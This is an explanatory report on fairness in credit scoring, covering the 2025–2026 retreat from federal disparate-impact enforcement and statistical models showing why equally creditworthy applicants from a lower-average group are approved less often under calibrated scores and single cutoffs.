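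The plaintiff in such a claim does not have to prove intent, but must identify a practice that produces a statistically significant disparity between a protected group and others. The lender must then show that the practice serves a legitimate purpose. According to Coots and colleagues, the only purpose courts have accepted in lending cases is assessing creditworthiness. Even if the lender shows this, the plaintiff can win by identifying an alternative that would serve the purpose equally well with less disparity. Equally accurate models with smaller gaps matter most at this last step.

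Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop enforcing it and to remove it from their regulations (Executive Order 14281). A year later, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) deleted the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements ECOA, and declared that the act does not provide for disparate-impact liability (CFPB, *12 CFR Part 1002*). The change took effect on July 21, 2026. The bureau had never taken this position before, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). The Federal Trade Commission ended its own enforcement in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

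An executive order cannot change a statute, and it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading of this one. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs challenged the rule in Washington, D.C., in May 2026, according to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit in October. No court appears to have ruled in either case by early December.

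The Fair Housing Act separately protects mortgage applicants. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that this act allows disparate-impact claims, and the executive order left that precedent in place. Some states also have their own rules. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including those in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The Mortgage Bankers Association is asking a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

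None of these federal rules directly protects a creditworthy person whom a lender rejects because less-educated people tend to have lower scores. To bring a disparate-impact claim, that person would have to show that the score also disadvantages a protected group they belong to, such as a racial minority.

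## Why equally creditworthy applicants receive different scores

In the example of two hundred applicants, creditworthy people have an average score of 0.68 in H and 0.54 in L. Such a difference can arise because scores tend to fall back toward the average of a person's own group, which is lower in L. It can also arise because creditworthy people in L tend to be closer to the borderline between repaying and defaulting, so they are more likely to be refused a loan over an error in the score.

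Separating these effects requires a finer measure than whether an applicant would repay. Suppose every applicant has a repayment ability, *A*, which is above zero for people who would repay and below zero for people who would default. Someone with an ability of 2 would repay comfortably, and someone with 0.1 would only just manage to. In this section, a score is an estimate of *A* unless stated as a chance of repayment.

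### Regression toward group averages

Suppose that ability depends on income and thrift, and that the lender knows only income. People in H earn more on average, but at any given income the two groups are equally thrifty. If one person from each group has the same ability, the person from L probably has the lower income and makes up for it by being thriftier. A score based on income will therefore tend to be lower for the person from L, because the lender can't see that person's thrift.

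Reich expresses this in a simple model. Within each group,

*A* = *S* + *e*,

where the score *S* = E[*A*|*X*] is the best estimate of ability from the inputs *X*, and *e* is the part of ability that the inputs miss (thrift, in the example). The model assumes that the inputs account for the whole difference between the groups, so *e* averages zero in both. It also assumes that *S* and *e* are independent and normally distributed, with variances σ*S*² and σ*e*². A group's average ability is μ, and the share of its variation in ability that the score captures is

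γ = σ*S*² / (σ*S*² + σ*e*²).

What score should a person with ability *a* expect? When two variables are jointly normal, the expected value of one rises in a straight line with the other:

E[*S*|*A* = *a*] = E[*S*] + (Cov(*S*, *A*) / Var(*A*)) × (*a* − E[*A*]).

Both *S* and *A* have the mean μ, because *e* averages zero. The covariance of *S* with *S* + *e* is just σ*S*², since *S* and *e* are independent, and the variance of *A* is σ*S*² + σ*e*². The slope of the line is therefore γ, and

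E[*S*|*A* = *a*, group *g*] = μ + γ(*a* − μ) = (1 − γ)μ + γ*a*,

with μ and γ taking the values for group *g*. The expected score is a weighted average of the person's own ability and the average ability of their group. Statisticians call this pull toward the average regression toward the mean. The less the lender knows about individuals, the stronger it is.

If γ is the same in both groups, the terms in *a* cancel when one group's expected score is subtracted from the other's. Two people of equal ability then differ in expected score by

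(1 − γ)(μ_H − μ_L),

whatever their ability. Take Reich's example, in which γ is one half and average ability is 0 in H and −1 in L. A person in H with an ability of 1 is one unit above the group's average. Half of that shows up in the inputs, so the expected score is 0.5. A person in L with the same ability is two units above average. Half of that shows up as well, but it only lifts the expected score from −1 to 0.

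Individual scores are spread around these expected values with a variance of γσ*e*², which is 0.5 here. With a cutoff of 1, the person in H has a 24% chance of reaching it and the person in L has an 8% chance. With a cutoff of −1, their chances are 98% and 92%.

If γ is 1, the score equals ability, so equally able people always get the same score; if γ is 0, everyone gets their group's average. The weakness of the score in the 2021 survey experiment suggests that γ is low, if the model applies to those data.

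### From scores to approvals

In Reich's main case, *S* and *e* both have a variance of 1 in each group. Half of group H is creditworthy, compared with 24% of group L. These base rates are far below those in the survey, so the model shows how the gap arises but doesn't estimate its size in practice.

Reich looks at two cutoffs, −1 and +1. A person with score *s* is creditworthy if *s* + *e* is above zero, and the chance of this is 16% at a score of −1, 50% at 0 and 84% at 1. By the profit rule, the cutoff of +1 suits a lender that loses about five times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. The cutoff of −1 suits a lender that loses only about a fifth as much as it earns, which would be unusual in consumer credit.

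The true positive rate follows by integration. Write φ for the standard normal density and Φ(*c*) for the share of a standard normal distribution below *c*. In H, the density of people with score *s* is φ(*s*), and a share Φ(*s*) of them are creditworthy. Since half the group is creditworthy,

TPR = 2∫φ(*s*)Φ(*s*)d*s* = 1 − Φ(*c*)²,

where the integral runs from the cutoff *c* upward. The rates for L have no such neat formula, but numerical integration is easy.

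| Cutoff | H | L | L with a more accurate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 97% | 88% | 98% |
| +1 | 29% | 9% | 23% |

At the low cutoff, the lender rejects 12% of creditworthy applicants in L and 2.5% of those in H. At the high cutoff, a creditworthy applicant in H is more than three times as likely to get a loan as one in L.

Reich describes the scores of creditworthy people as normally distributed, which is slightly wrong. Leaving out everyone with an ability below zero removes more people with low scores than with high ones, which skews the remaining distribution to the right. The error hardly matters here, because using a normal distribution with the correct mean and variance would change each of the four rates for the main case by less than one percentage point.

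The last column of the table shows what happens when the lender learns more about L. The variance of *S* in L rises to 1.6 and the variance of *e* falls to 0.4, which leaves the spread of ability unchanged and raises γ from 0.5 to 0.8. A person from L now has a lower expected score than an equally able person from H only if their ability is below two thirds. Above that, the person from L has the higher expected score, because scores in L follow ability more closely.

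Reich concludes that the groups' true positive rates become approximately equal. This holds at the low cutoff, where L's rate becomes slightly higher, but at the high cutoff a gap of 6 percentage points remains, down from 21.

Part of the remaining gap depends on whether the lender sets its cutoff on ability or on risk. When the error shrinks, a score of 1 in L corresponds to a 94% chance of repayment instead of 84%, so a fixed cutoff on ability becomes a stricter limit on risk for L. A lender following the profit rule would use risk. If it approved everyone with at least an 84% chance of repaying, it would accept scores of about 0.63 and above in L, and L's TPR would be 39%, above H's 29%. If it approved everyone with at least a 16% chance, L's TPR would be 93%, below H's 97%.

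The earlier version of Reich's paper also varies L's average ability from −0.5 to −1.5. The gap in true positive rates grows as this average falls. In every case, L needs a larger γ than H to close this gap at the high cutoff on ability.

### Closer to the borderline

Regression toward group averages depends on inputs, such as income, that carry the difference between the groups. Another kind of input is a measurement of ability itself, like an exam. The result is the person's ability plus some luck, and the luck has the same distribution in both groups:

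*X* = *A* + *u*.

Two people of equal ability now have the same chance of every possible result, whichever group they belong to. A score that depends on *X* alone therefore has the same expected value for both. If the lender approves everyone above a single cutoff, they are also equally likely to be approved.

The true positive rate is still lower in L. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, give an example with only two levels of ability. Everyone is good enough to pass. In L, 80% of people have an ability of 1 and 20% have an ability of 2, while in H the shares are the other way round. A test measures ability with a normal error whose variance is 1, and anyone who scores above zero passes. The test wrongly fails 16% of people with an ability of 1 and 2% of people with an ability of 2, in both groups. But L has more people at the lower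 level, so its false negative rate is

0.8 × 16% + 0.2 × 2% = 13%,

compared with 5% in H.

The chance of approval generally rises with ability, because people just above zero are easily mistaken for future defaulters and people far above it rarely are. A group's true positive rate is the average of that chance over its creditworthy members. In Reich's example, creditworthy people have an average ability of 1.13 in H and 0.83 in L. About two thirds of those in L have an ability below 1, compared with about half in H.

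Borsboom and colleagues identify this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup changes when the subgroups are combined. They imagine 50 women and 50 men looking for public-sector jobs. The police hire 80% of applicants of either sex, and the fire department hires 30%. If 40 of the women and ten of the men apply to the police and the rest apply to the fire department, 35 women and only 20 men find a job. In credit scoring, levels of ability correspond to the two departments. At each level, H and L have the same chance of approval, but creditworthy people in L are more often at levels where that chance is low.

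The effect also occurs outside testing. Heesen and Romeijn (2019), in *Epistemic Diversity and Editor Decisions*, apply it to a journal editor who judges papers on unbiased but imperfect reviews. If one research program produces better papers on average, the editor will reject a larger share of the good papers from the other program, even if the editor ignores which program each paper comes from.

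In Reich's model, the gap arises partly because scores regress toward group averages and partly because creditworthy people in L are closer to the borderline on average. In the main case, the average score of creditworthy people is 0.56 in H and −0.08 in L, a difference of about 0.65. Regression accounts for 0.50 of this, because the expected score at any given ability is 0.50 lower in L than in H. The other 0.15 arises because creditworthy people in L have less ability on average.

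The gap in approvals can be separated in the same way. At a cutoff of 0, the TPR is 75% in H and 45% in L. If people in L were scored in the same way as equally able people in H, their TPR would be 70%. Five of the 30 percentage points therefore arise because they are closer to the borderline, and the other 25 come from regression toward the group averages. The proportions would differ at other cutoffs and with other values of γ.

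### The same noise for everyone

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, also study inputs that measure everyone equally badly, but they examine how far predictions are from the truth on average. They find that predictions treat the groups differently even under deliberately favorable conditions: the developer has unlimited data, the outcome is unbiased, the same formula links the true characteristics to the outcome in both groups, and everyone's inputs contain the same amount of noise.

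In their example, the quantity to be predicted averages 1 in the lower group and 4 in the higher one, with variances of 0.5 and 1. The lower group is twice as large, so the overall average is 2. (The paper's text names the other group as the larger, but its calculations fit this one.) The developer has a noisy measurement *x* of each person, with an error variance of 1. The true values have a variance of 8/3 across the whole population, so the best straight-line prediction from *x* has a slope of (8/3)/(8/3 + 1) = 8/11. The prediction is

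(8/11)*x* + 6/11.

The score averages about 1.27 for the lower group, which is 3/11 too high, and about 3.45 for the higher group, which is 6/11 too low. The noise pulls both groups' average scores toward the overall average because the developer does not know which group each applicant is in.

The lower group is overestimated on average, but it can still have a lower true positive rate (TPR). Suppose that people are creditworthy if their true value is above 2, and that a lender approves everyone with a prediction above 2. The TPR is then 93% in the higher group and 62% in the lower one. In both groups, the predictions are on average too high for people whose true value is below 2 and too low for people above it. Most of the lower group is below 2, so its average error is positive, but this doesn't help its few creditworthy members. Most of them are just above 2, where a small measurement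 error in the wrong direction is enough for a rejection.

Khani and Liang use two measures of error. The residual is the true value minus the prediction, so its average shows whether a group's predictions are too low or too high. The squared error measures how far off the predictions are in either direction. Both are averaged over everyone in the group, whereas the TPR covers only creditworthy people and changes only when an error puts one of them on the wrong side of the cutoff. With noise, a group-blind prediction produces a gap in average residuals whenever the groups' averages differ. The gap in squared errors also depends on the groups' variances and relative sizes.

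When the developer adds the group label, the model pulls each person's prediction toward their group's average. This makes the average residual zero in both groups, but people with the same true value no longer get the same predictions. In the example, the slope falls to 0.4, and predictions average 1.8 higher for people in the higher group than for equally able people in the lower one. The regression formula gives this gap as (1 − 0.4) × (4 − 1) = 1.8.

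Khani and Liang also added noise to real data on crime in US communities, law students' final grades and secondary school students' final grades. As the noise grew, blind predictions increasingly overestimated one group relative to the other, except between male and female law students, whose averages were similar. Leaving out inputs, which is equivalent to adding unlimited noise to them, had much the same effect. A lender that lacks some relevant information can therefore expect errors of this kind even if the information it has is equally good for everyone.

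### When the lender uses the group label

The idea that a group's average can affect the treatment of its individual members is much older than machine learning. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, consider an employer who cannot observe workers' skill and relies on a test. As in the measurement model above, the test result is true skill plus an independent error. The employer also knows which group each worker belongs to. Its best estimate of a worker's skill from a result *x* is

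(1 − γ)μ + γ*x*,

where μ is the group's average skill and γ is the reliability of the test, meaning the share of the variance in results that reflects real differences in skill. On average, a worker's test result equals their skill *a*, so their expected estimate is (1 − γ)μ + γ*a*. This is exactly the formula from Reich's model. If γ is the same in both groups, a worker from the lower-average group is paid less, on average, than an equally skilled worker from the other.

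In Aigner and Cain's model, the group average enters the estimate because the employer uses the group label. A test result of 1 is weaker evidence when the applicant's group averages −1, because more of the result is likely to be luck. An employer that ignored the label would judge all results of 1 alike. In Reich's model, the lender never learns the label, and the group average enters through the income, debts and assets used to calculate the score.

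The practical difference appears when the label is withheld. Suppose abilities are as in Reich's example, the test has a reliability of one half, and a lender approves everyone above 0, either on the test alone or on the estimate of ability. The TPR in H is 75% in every case, and the TPR in L is as follows.

| Inputs | Label withheld | Label used |
|---|---|---|
| A test with the same error for everyone | 70% | 45% |
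| Inputs that account for the group difference | 45% | 45% |

A lender that uses both the test and the label requires a test result above 1 from applicants in L, but only above 0 from applicants in H. Withholding the label from this lender removes the extra requirement and most of the gap. Withholding it changes nothing for a lender whose inputs already account for the group difference. The two lenders that produce the same 45% use information identically, in the sense that their estimates and the applicants' abilities have the same joint distribution. Reich notes that the older model is a special case of the newer one, in which the inputs are an unbiased test and the group label.

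Aigner and Cain treat a test result as ability plus an error that is unrelated to ability. The error adds variation, so test results vary more than ability does. Reich instead treats ability as the score plus an error that is unrelated to the score. Scores then vary less than ability, because they leave out whatever the lender doesn't know.

Aigner and Cain did not regard unequal pay for equally skilled workers as economic discrimination if each group's average pay matched its average productivity. But they called the resulting inequality "profoundly disturbing" and expected it to shrink as employers learned more about their workers. They also doubted that groups with different averages would often have the same γ. For example, if one group has had better schooling or training, its skills may well vary more or less than the other group's. The same doubt applies to Reich's main case. When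 γ differs between groups, the gap in expected scores varies with ability and can even change direction, as it did when L had the more accurate score.

### Fair measurement and fair selection

Borsboom and colleagues distinguish between treating equally able people equally and serving each group equally well. A test has *measurement invariance* if people of the same ability have the same distribution of results, whatever their group. A selection procedure has *selection invariance* if its TPR, false positive rate, PPV and NPV are the same in every group.

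Borsboom and colleagues prove that measurement invariance does not guarantee selection invariance. If ability is normally distributed with the same variance in both groups but a higher average in H, and an imperfect test has measurement invariance, then a single cutoff produces a higher TPR and PPV in H and a lower FPR and higher NPV in L. *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited* (Heesen and Romeijn, 2022) corrects some errors in the case of unequal variances and extends the result beyond normal distributions.

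Borsboom and colleagues simulated two equally large groups whose average abilities were one standard deviation apart, and selected either the top 5% or the top 25% of everyone tested. They varied the test's reliability from 1 down to 0.7. Unless the test was perfect or nearly so, the TPR was five to ten percentage points lower in L. The difference in PPV grew to as much as 20 points as the test became less reliable.

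They also suggest reducing these differences by improving the test near the cutoff, where mistakes are most common. Candidates there would answer extra questions chosen to distinguish people just above the required ability from people just below it. Everyone near the cutoff would get the same treatment, so the procedure would keep measurement invariance. It would not remove the gap entirely, because some error would remain.

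The PPV result reflects Kelley's paradox. A test can be fair to people of equal ability, giving them the same expected result whatever their group, even though people with the same result differ in average ability between groups. On the imaginary test with a reliability of one half, a person with an ability of 1 has an expected result of 1 in either group. But among people with a result of 1, the average ability is 0.5 in H and 0 in L.

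With Reich's score, by contrast, people who score 1 have an average ability of 1 in both groups, but people with an ability of 1 have an average score of 0.5 in H and 0 in L. In these normal models, if the groups' average abilities differ, an imperfect score that makes equal scores mean equal expected ability will give equally able people from different groups different scores on average.

Borsboom and colleagues think measurement invariance is the better standard for deciding whether a test is biased. Otherwise, they argue, an intelligence test could count as unbiased even though equally intelligent people from different ethnic groups had different expected scores. They also object that fairness in prediction depends on a somewhat arbitrary choice of what to predict and when. Credit scores have this problem because a person might pay next year's utility bills but default on a five-year loan.

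Still, their preference only partly applies to lending. A school can test applicants on the ability it wants to measure, while a lender mostly has facts about people's lives. Income is one reason people can repay, not a noisy measurement of their ability to repay. Payment records are more like test results because they show how a person handled earlier debts, though luck also affects them. A typical credit score combines both kinds of information or relies mainly on payment records, so it may fall somewhere between the two models.

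The Federal Reserve found that Black borrowers defaulted more often than others with similar scores. Kelley's paradox would predict this for a group with lower average repayment when the lender does not use the group label. The finding does not show that measurement error was the cause, because Black borrowers might also have been more likely to lose a job or income after they were scored. For education, it would help to know whether less-educated people default more often than others with the same score. If they do, their scores are probably not adjusted all the way toward their own group's average, and being closer to the borderline explains more of their lower true positive rate than it does in Reich's model.

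## When the gap appears, and when it holds at every cutoff

Reich's normal model explains the gap when each group's abilities follow a bell curve, but real abilities may not. Reich also proves that creditworthy people in group L can get loans as often as those in H only if at least one of two conditions holds. This result assumes nothing about the distribution of ability or how the lender chooses whom to approve, but it applies to a single set of decisions. Whether the gap persists at every cutoff depends on how the two groups' scores are distributed.

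### Closing the gap at one cutoff

Write *a* for the share of a group that the lender approves and *b* for the group's base rate. Approved applicants who would repay make up a share PPV × *a* of the group, and creditworthy applicants make up a share *b*. Therefore

TPR = PPV × *a* / *b*.

In the example of two hundred applicants, a cutoff of 0.8 gives a true positive rate of 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.59 = 68% in H and 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.41 = 39% in L. The PPV is 80% in both groups, so the whole gap comes from *a*/*b*, which is 0.85 in H and 0.49 in L.

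L is over-represented when its share of approvals exceeds its share of creditworthy applicants. This also depends on the ratio *a*/*b*, and happens exactly when a_L/b_L is greater than a_H/b_H. Group sizes don't matter because they affect both shares in the same way and cancel in the comparison.

The theorem assumes that L has the lower base rate and that the lender is sometimes right and sometimes wrong about both creditworthy applicants and future defaulters in each group. If the TPR in L is at least as high as in H, then at least one of these conditions holds:

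- L is over-represented among approvals.
- The lender's decisions are more accurate for L, in the sense that L's PPV is at least as high as H's and its NPV is higher.

To prove this, suppose L is not over-represented, so a_L/b_L is no greater than a_H/b_H. Since the TPR is the PPV times *a*/*b*, L can match H's TPR only if its PPV is at least as high as H's, which is half of the accuracy condition.

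The other half follows from the creditworthy applicants whom the lender rejects. They make up a share (1 − NPV) × (1 − *a*) of their group, so the false negative rate is

FNR = (1 − NPV) × (1 − *a*) / *b*.

L has a lower base rate than H and is not over-represented, so its approval rate is also lower. The ratio (1 − *a*)/*b* is therefore larger in L, since its numerator is larger and its denominator is smaller. L's false negative rate can then be as low as H's only if 1 − NPV is smaller in L, meaning L's NPV is higher.

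We need to assume that the lender makes mistakes because a lender with perfect foresight would close the gap without over-representing L or being more accurate about L than about the other group.

Better accuracy is no longer an alternative to over-representation if L's false positive rate must also be at least as high as H's. Reich proves that L must then be over-represented. The reason is easiest to see when the rates are equal. If the lender approves a share *t* of creditworthy applicants and a share *f* of future defaulters in both groups, then *a* = *tb* + *f*(1 − *b*), and

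*a*/*b* = *t* + *f*(1 − *b*)/*b*.

L has more future defaulters for each creditworthy applicant, so the last term is larger in L, and so is *a*/*b*.

### Why meeting a condition may not be enough

At a cutoff of 0.5 in the example, L receives 50 of the 130 approvals (38%) but has 41 of the 100 creditworthy applicants (41%). Its PPV is also lower than H's. Neither condition holds, so the theorem guarantees that L has the lower TPR. At a cutoff of 0.8, L receives only 29% of approvals, but the accuracy condition holds because the PPVs are equal and the NPV is higher in L (69%) than in H (62%). L's TPR is still 29 percentage points lower. The conditions are necessary for closing the gap, but meeting one is not always enough to close it.

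L can also have a lower TPR when it is over-represented among approvals relative to its share of creditworthy applicants. If a lender approves nearly everybody, L's share of approvals is close to its share of all applicants, which is larger than its share of creditworthy ones. In Reich's extreme example, two equally large groups have base rates of 10% and 90%. If the lender approves virtually everyone, L receives half of the approvals but has only a tenth of the creditworthy applicants. In the main case of the normal model, with equally large groups and the low cutoff of −1, L receives 37% of approvals and has 32% of the creditworthy applicants, but its TPR is 88%, compared with 97% for the other group.

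Whether the gap closes depends on the PPV and *a*/*b* together. The TPRs are equal when

a_L / a_H = (b_L / b_H) × (PPV_H / PPV_L).

*Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) derives the same relationship for tax audits, where the base rate is the share of taxpayers who misreport their income. If a lender approves 50 people in H, it would need to approve about 35 in L to have equal TPRs and equal PPVs. But only 20 people in L have a score of 0.8, so the lender would also have to approve people with a score of 0.5. That would lower the PPV in L and raise the number of approvals needed for equal TPRs to about 44.

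PPV and NPV are also imperfect measures of accuracy because they change with the base rate. Suppose a lender approves 80% of creditworthy applicants and 20% of future defaulters in both groups, so it separates the two kinds of applicant equally well in each group. If the base rates are 59% in H and 41% in L, the PPV is 85% in H and 74% in L, while the NPV is 74% in H and 85% in L. Because fewer of L's members would repay, its approvals are right less often and its rejections are right more often.

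The *area under the curve* (AUC) depends less directly on the base rate. It is the chance that a randomly chosen creditworthy applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen future defaulter, with ties counted as half. In the example, the AUC is 75% in both groups, so L's higher NPV at a cutoff of 0.8 doesn't mean the score is better at distinguishing creditworthy applicants from future defaulters in L. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* plots PPV for a family of score distributions and finds that PPV rises with the base rate when the cutoff and the AUC are held fixed. L's PPV will therefore tend to be lower than H's even when the score separates both groups equally well, which makes the PPV half of the accuracy condition the harder one to meet.

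### A gap at every cutoff

Reich's theorem applies to one cutoff at a time and requires the approval rates and predictive values at that cutoff. If the score is calibrated within groups, the groups' score distributions are enough to determine whether the gap holds at every cutoff.

Let *f*(*s*) be the share of a group with score *s*. By calibration, a fraction *s* of these people would repay. The TPR at a cutoff *c* is therefore

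TPR(*c*) = [sum of *s* × *f*(*s*) over all scores *s* ≥ *c*] / *b*.

For L at a cutoff of 0.5, the true positive rate is (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.2) / 0.41 = 76%. The false positive rate uses the same formula, with 1 − *s* in place of *s* and 1 − *b* in place of *b*.

The ratio f_H(*s*)/f_L(*s*) is the share of H with score *s* divided by the share of L with that score. If this ratio rises with the score, L has both a lower TPR and a lower FPR than H at every cutoff that approves some applicants and rejects others.

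The proof starts with creditworthy people only. Among those in H, the share with score *s* is *s* × f_H(*s*) / b_H, and among those in L it is *s* × f_L(*s*) / b_L. Dividing one by the other gives

*r*(*s*) = (b_L / b_H) × f_H(*s*) / f_L(*s*).

The factor *s* cancels because people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups. This leaves the original ratio multiplied by a constant, so *r* also rises with the score.

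At any cutoff, TPR_H/TPR_L is the average of *r* over the creditworthy people in L whom the lender approves. If the lender approves everyone, both TPRs are 100%, so this average is 1. Raising the cutoff removes the people with the lowest *r*, so the average rises. H's TPR is therefore higher than L's at every cutoff above the lowest score. The argument for future defaulters is the same, except that 1 − *s* cancels instead of *s*.

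In the example of two hundred applicants, the ratios are 20/50 = 0.4 at a score of 0.2, 30/30 = 1 at 0.5 and 50/20 = 2.5 at 0.8. They rise with the score, so L must have a lower TPR and a lower FPR at both cutoffs, and it does. Multiplying the ratios by 41/59 gives *r* values of 0.28, 0.69 and 1.74. The last value equals the TPR in H divided by the TPR in L at a cutoff of 0.8.

The proof assumes that people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups. That rate doesn't have to equal the score, so the proof also covers scores on an arbitrary scale, such as 300 to 850. Statisticians call a steadily rising ratio of this kind a *monotone likelihood ratio*. Two bell curves with the same spread and different averages always have one, which is why the gap in the main case of the normal model holds at every cutoff.

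Unlike the TPR, the ratio depends only on applicants' scores and groups. A lender that knew its applicants' education could therefore check whether the ratio rose, even without repayment outcomes for the people it rejected. The lender would still have to assume that applicants with equal scores below its cutoff would repay at equal rates.

That assumption fails in the 2003 FICO data on race, where Black people repaid less often than white people with the same score. Correcting for this means multiplying the ratio of white to Black people in each score range by the ratio of their repayment rates. At scores of 2 or less, this raises the ratio from 0.23 to about 0.4. Above 98, the ratio is about 10 and barely changes, because the repayment rates are almost equal. The correction therefore narrows the contrast between the bottom and the top of the scale but leaves most of it. These figures cover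 only the two ends, so they do not show that the ratio rises all the way between them.

### When the ratio does not rise steadily

A steadily rising ratio guarantees a gap at every cutoff, but a weaker condition is enough. Derbazi (2026), in *Stochastic Ordering under Weaker Likelihood-Ratio Shape Conditions*, proves a general result about when one distribution has a smaller share than another above every point. Applied to credit scores, the result implies a gap at every cutoff if some dividing score meets two conditions. Each score at or below it must be at least as common among creditworthy people in L as among those in H, and each score above it must be less common among creditworthy people in L.

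A cutoff in the lower part of the range then rejects only people with scores that are more common in L, and a cutoff in the upper part approves only people with scores that are more common in H. In both cases, L has a lower true positive rate. The following distribution of scores among creditworthy people is an example.

| Score | Share in H | Share in L | TPR in H with this cutoff | TPR in L with this cutoff |
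|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.4 | 20% | 40% | 85% | 80% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 30% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 10% | 30% | 10% |

The ratio of H to L falls from 0.75 to 0.5 before it rises to 1.17 and then 3, but L still has the lower TPR at every cutoff that rejects anyone.

However, the false positive rates do not follow the same order at every cutoff. If these scores are calibrated, a cutoff of 0.4 approves 50.8% of future defaulters in L and 50.3% of those in H. A steadily rising ratio rules out such a reversal.

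In Reich and Vijaykumar's experiment with more than 800 inputs, which used scores adjusted to be calibrated in each group, the false positive rate was slightly higher in L. The ratio of H to L cannot rise steadily in their data unless this reversal is due to chance.

### Why a lower base rate is not enough

For a calibrated score, a group's base rate equals its average score, but its TPR also depends on how the scores are spread around that average. As *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* points out, the full distribution of risk and the cutoff together determine all the usual error rates.

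Suppose half the people in L have a score of 0.1 and the other half have 0.9, while everyone in H has 0.6. The scores are calibrated in both groups, so the base rate is 50% in L and 60% in H. Of every 100 people in L, 50 would repay, and 45 of those 50 have a score of 0.9.

| Cutoff | TPR in H | TPR in L | FPR in H | FPR in L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.1, up to 0.6 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 10% |
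| Above 0.6, up to 0.9 | 0% | 90% | 0% | 10% |

At a cutoff of 0.5, creditworthy people in L do slightly worse than those in H. A cutoff of 0.75 suits a lender that loses three times as much on a default as it earns on a good loan. At that cutoff, creditworthy people in H do worse, because the lender rejects everyone in H, including the 60% who would repay, and approves the safer half of L. The ratio of H applicants to L applicants is zero at a score of 0.1, has no finite value at 0.6 because nobody in L has that score, and is zero again at 0.9. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) derives an identity for an average over all cutoffs, but such an average would hide this change of direction.

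The example contradicts the common claim that applying one threshold to a calibrated score produces a higher false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. Long (2020) makes this claim in *Fairness in machine learning*, reasoning that this group has more people above the threshold, and therefore more false positives, but fewer actual negatives to divide them by. But a group with a higher average score need not have more people above a particular threshold, and in the example H has none above 0.75. The claim is plausible in Long's main illustration, which uses people's strides to predict who is over six feet tall, because men's strides are distributed much like women's but are longer on average.

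Simple examples can make the claim look more general than it is. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) repeats Grant's example of predicting which thieves will reoffend. Professionals have a 90% chance of reoffending and amateurs a 10% chance. One group has 100 professionals and ten amateurs, and the other has ten professionals and 100 amateurs. Predicting that all professionals and no amateurs will reoffend gives a false negative rate of 1% in the first group and 53% in the second, and false positive rates of 53% and 1%. The ratio must rise when there are only two possible scores, because the group with the higher base rate must have more people with the higher score, but it may not rise when there are three or more.

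More realistic distributions can also reverse the gap. If scores in both groups follow bell curves but are more spread out in L, the ratio of H to L eventually falls at the top of the scale, even if H has the higher average, so L has the higher TPR at a strict enough cutoff. For education, this could happen if the lender's data separated good risks from bad ones much better among less-educated applicants, but Reich and Vijaykumar's results at a cutoff of 0.9 suggest the opposite.

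A gap can appear at one cutoff even when both groups have the same base rate. Garg, Kim and Reingold (2019), in *Tracking and Improving Information in the Service of Fairness*, imagine a lender that predicts perfectly who will repay in one group but gives everyone in the other a score of 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.7, the lender approves every creditworthy applicant in the first group and none in the second, even if half of each group would repay.

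The gap can hold at every cutoff, though, only if L has a lower base rate than H, provided that the score is calibrated and nobody has a score of exactly zero. Calibration makes the share of a group's creditworthy people with score *s* equal to *s* × *f*(*s*) / *b*, where *f*(*s*) is the share of the whole group with that score and *b* is the group's base rate. The average of 1/*s* among creditworthy people is therefore the sum of *f*(*s*) / *b* over all scores, which equals 1/*b* because the shares *f*(*s*) add up to 1. If creditworthy people in L are less likely than those in H to reach each cutoff, their scores are lower overall and their average of 1/*s* is higher. So 1/*b* is higher in L, and its base rate is lower.

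Suppose the perfect predictions in Garg and colleagues' example become slightly imperfect, so that half of the first group has a score of 0.95 and the other half has 0.05. The base rates are still equal. At a cutoff of 0.7, the TPR is 95% in the first group and zero in the second, but at a cutoff of 0.3 it is 95% in the first and 100% in the second.

### The same ROC curve, at different points

If two groups have the same ROC curve, the lender can achieve the same combinations of TPR and FPR in both. But the curve does not show which cutoff produces each point, so a single cutoff may still give the two groups different rates.

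*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* distinguishes between identical and matching ROC curves. Two groups' curves are *identical* if every cutoff gives both groups the same TPR and FPR, which rules out a gap. They are *matching* if they trace the same line but a given cutoff may fall at different points on it, so one group can still have a lower TPR at that cutoff.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, simulate 20,000 people in two equally large groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. Each person has a signal that separates positive from negative outcomes equally well in both groups. The score is the probability of a positive outcome, given the signal and the group's base rate. At a cutoff of 0.5, the true positive rate is 71.8% in the group with the higher base rate and 47.4% in the other. The false positive rates are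 26.7% and 9.3%, respectively. They report that the gap does not close at any cutoff.

The difference comes from the odds of repayment before seeing the signal, which are even in H and 3 to 7 in L. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the signal equal these starting odds multiplied by how many times as likely the signal is for a creditworthy person as for a future defaulter. To reach a score of 0.5, a person in H needs a signal that is at least as likely for a creditworthy person as for a future defaulter, while a person in L needs one that is at least 7/3 times as likely. The same cutoff therefore requires stronger evidence in L and falls at a lower point on L's curve.

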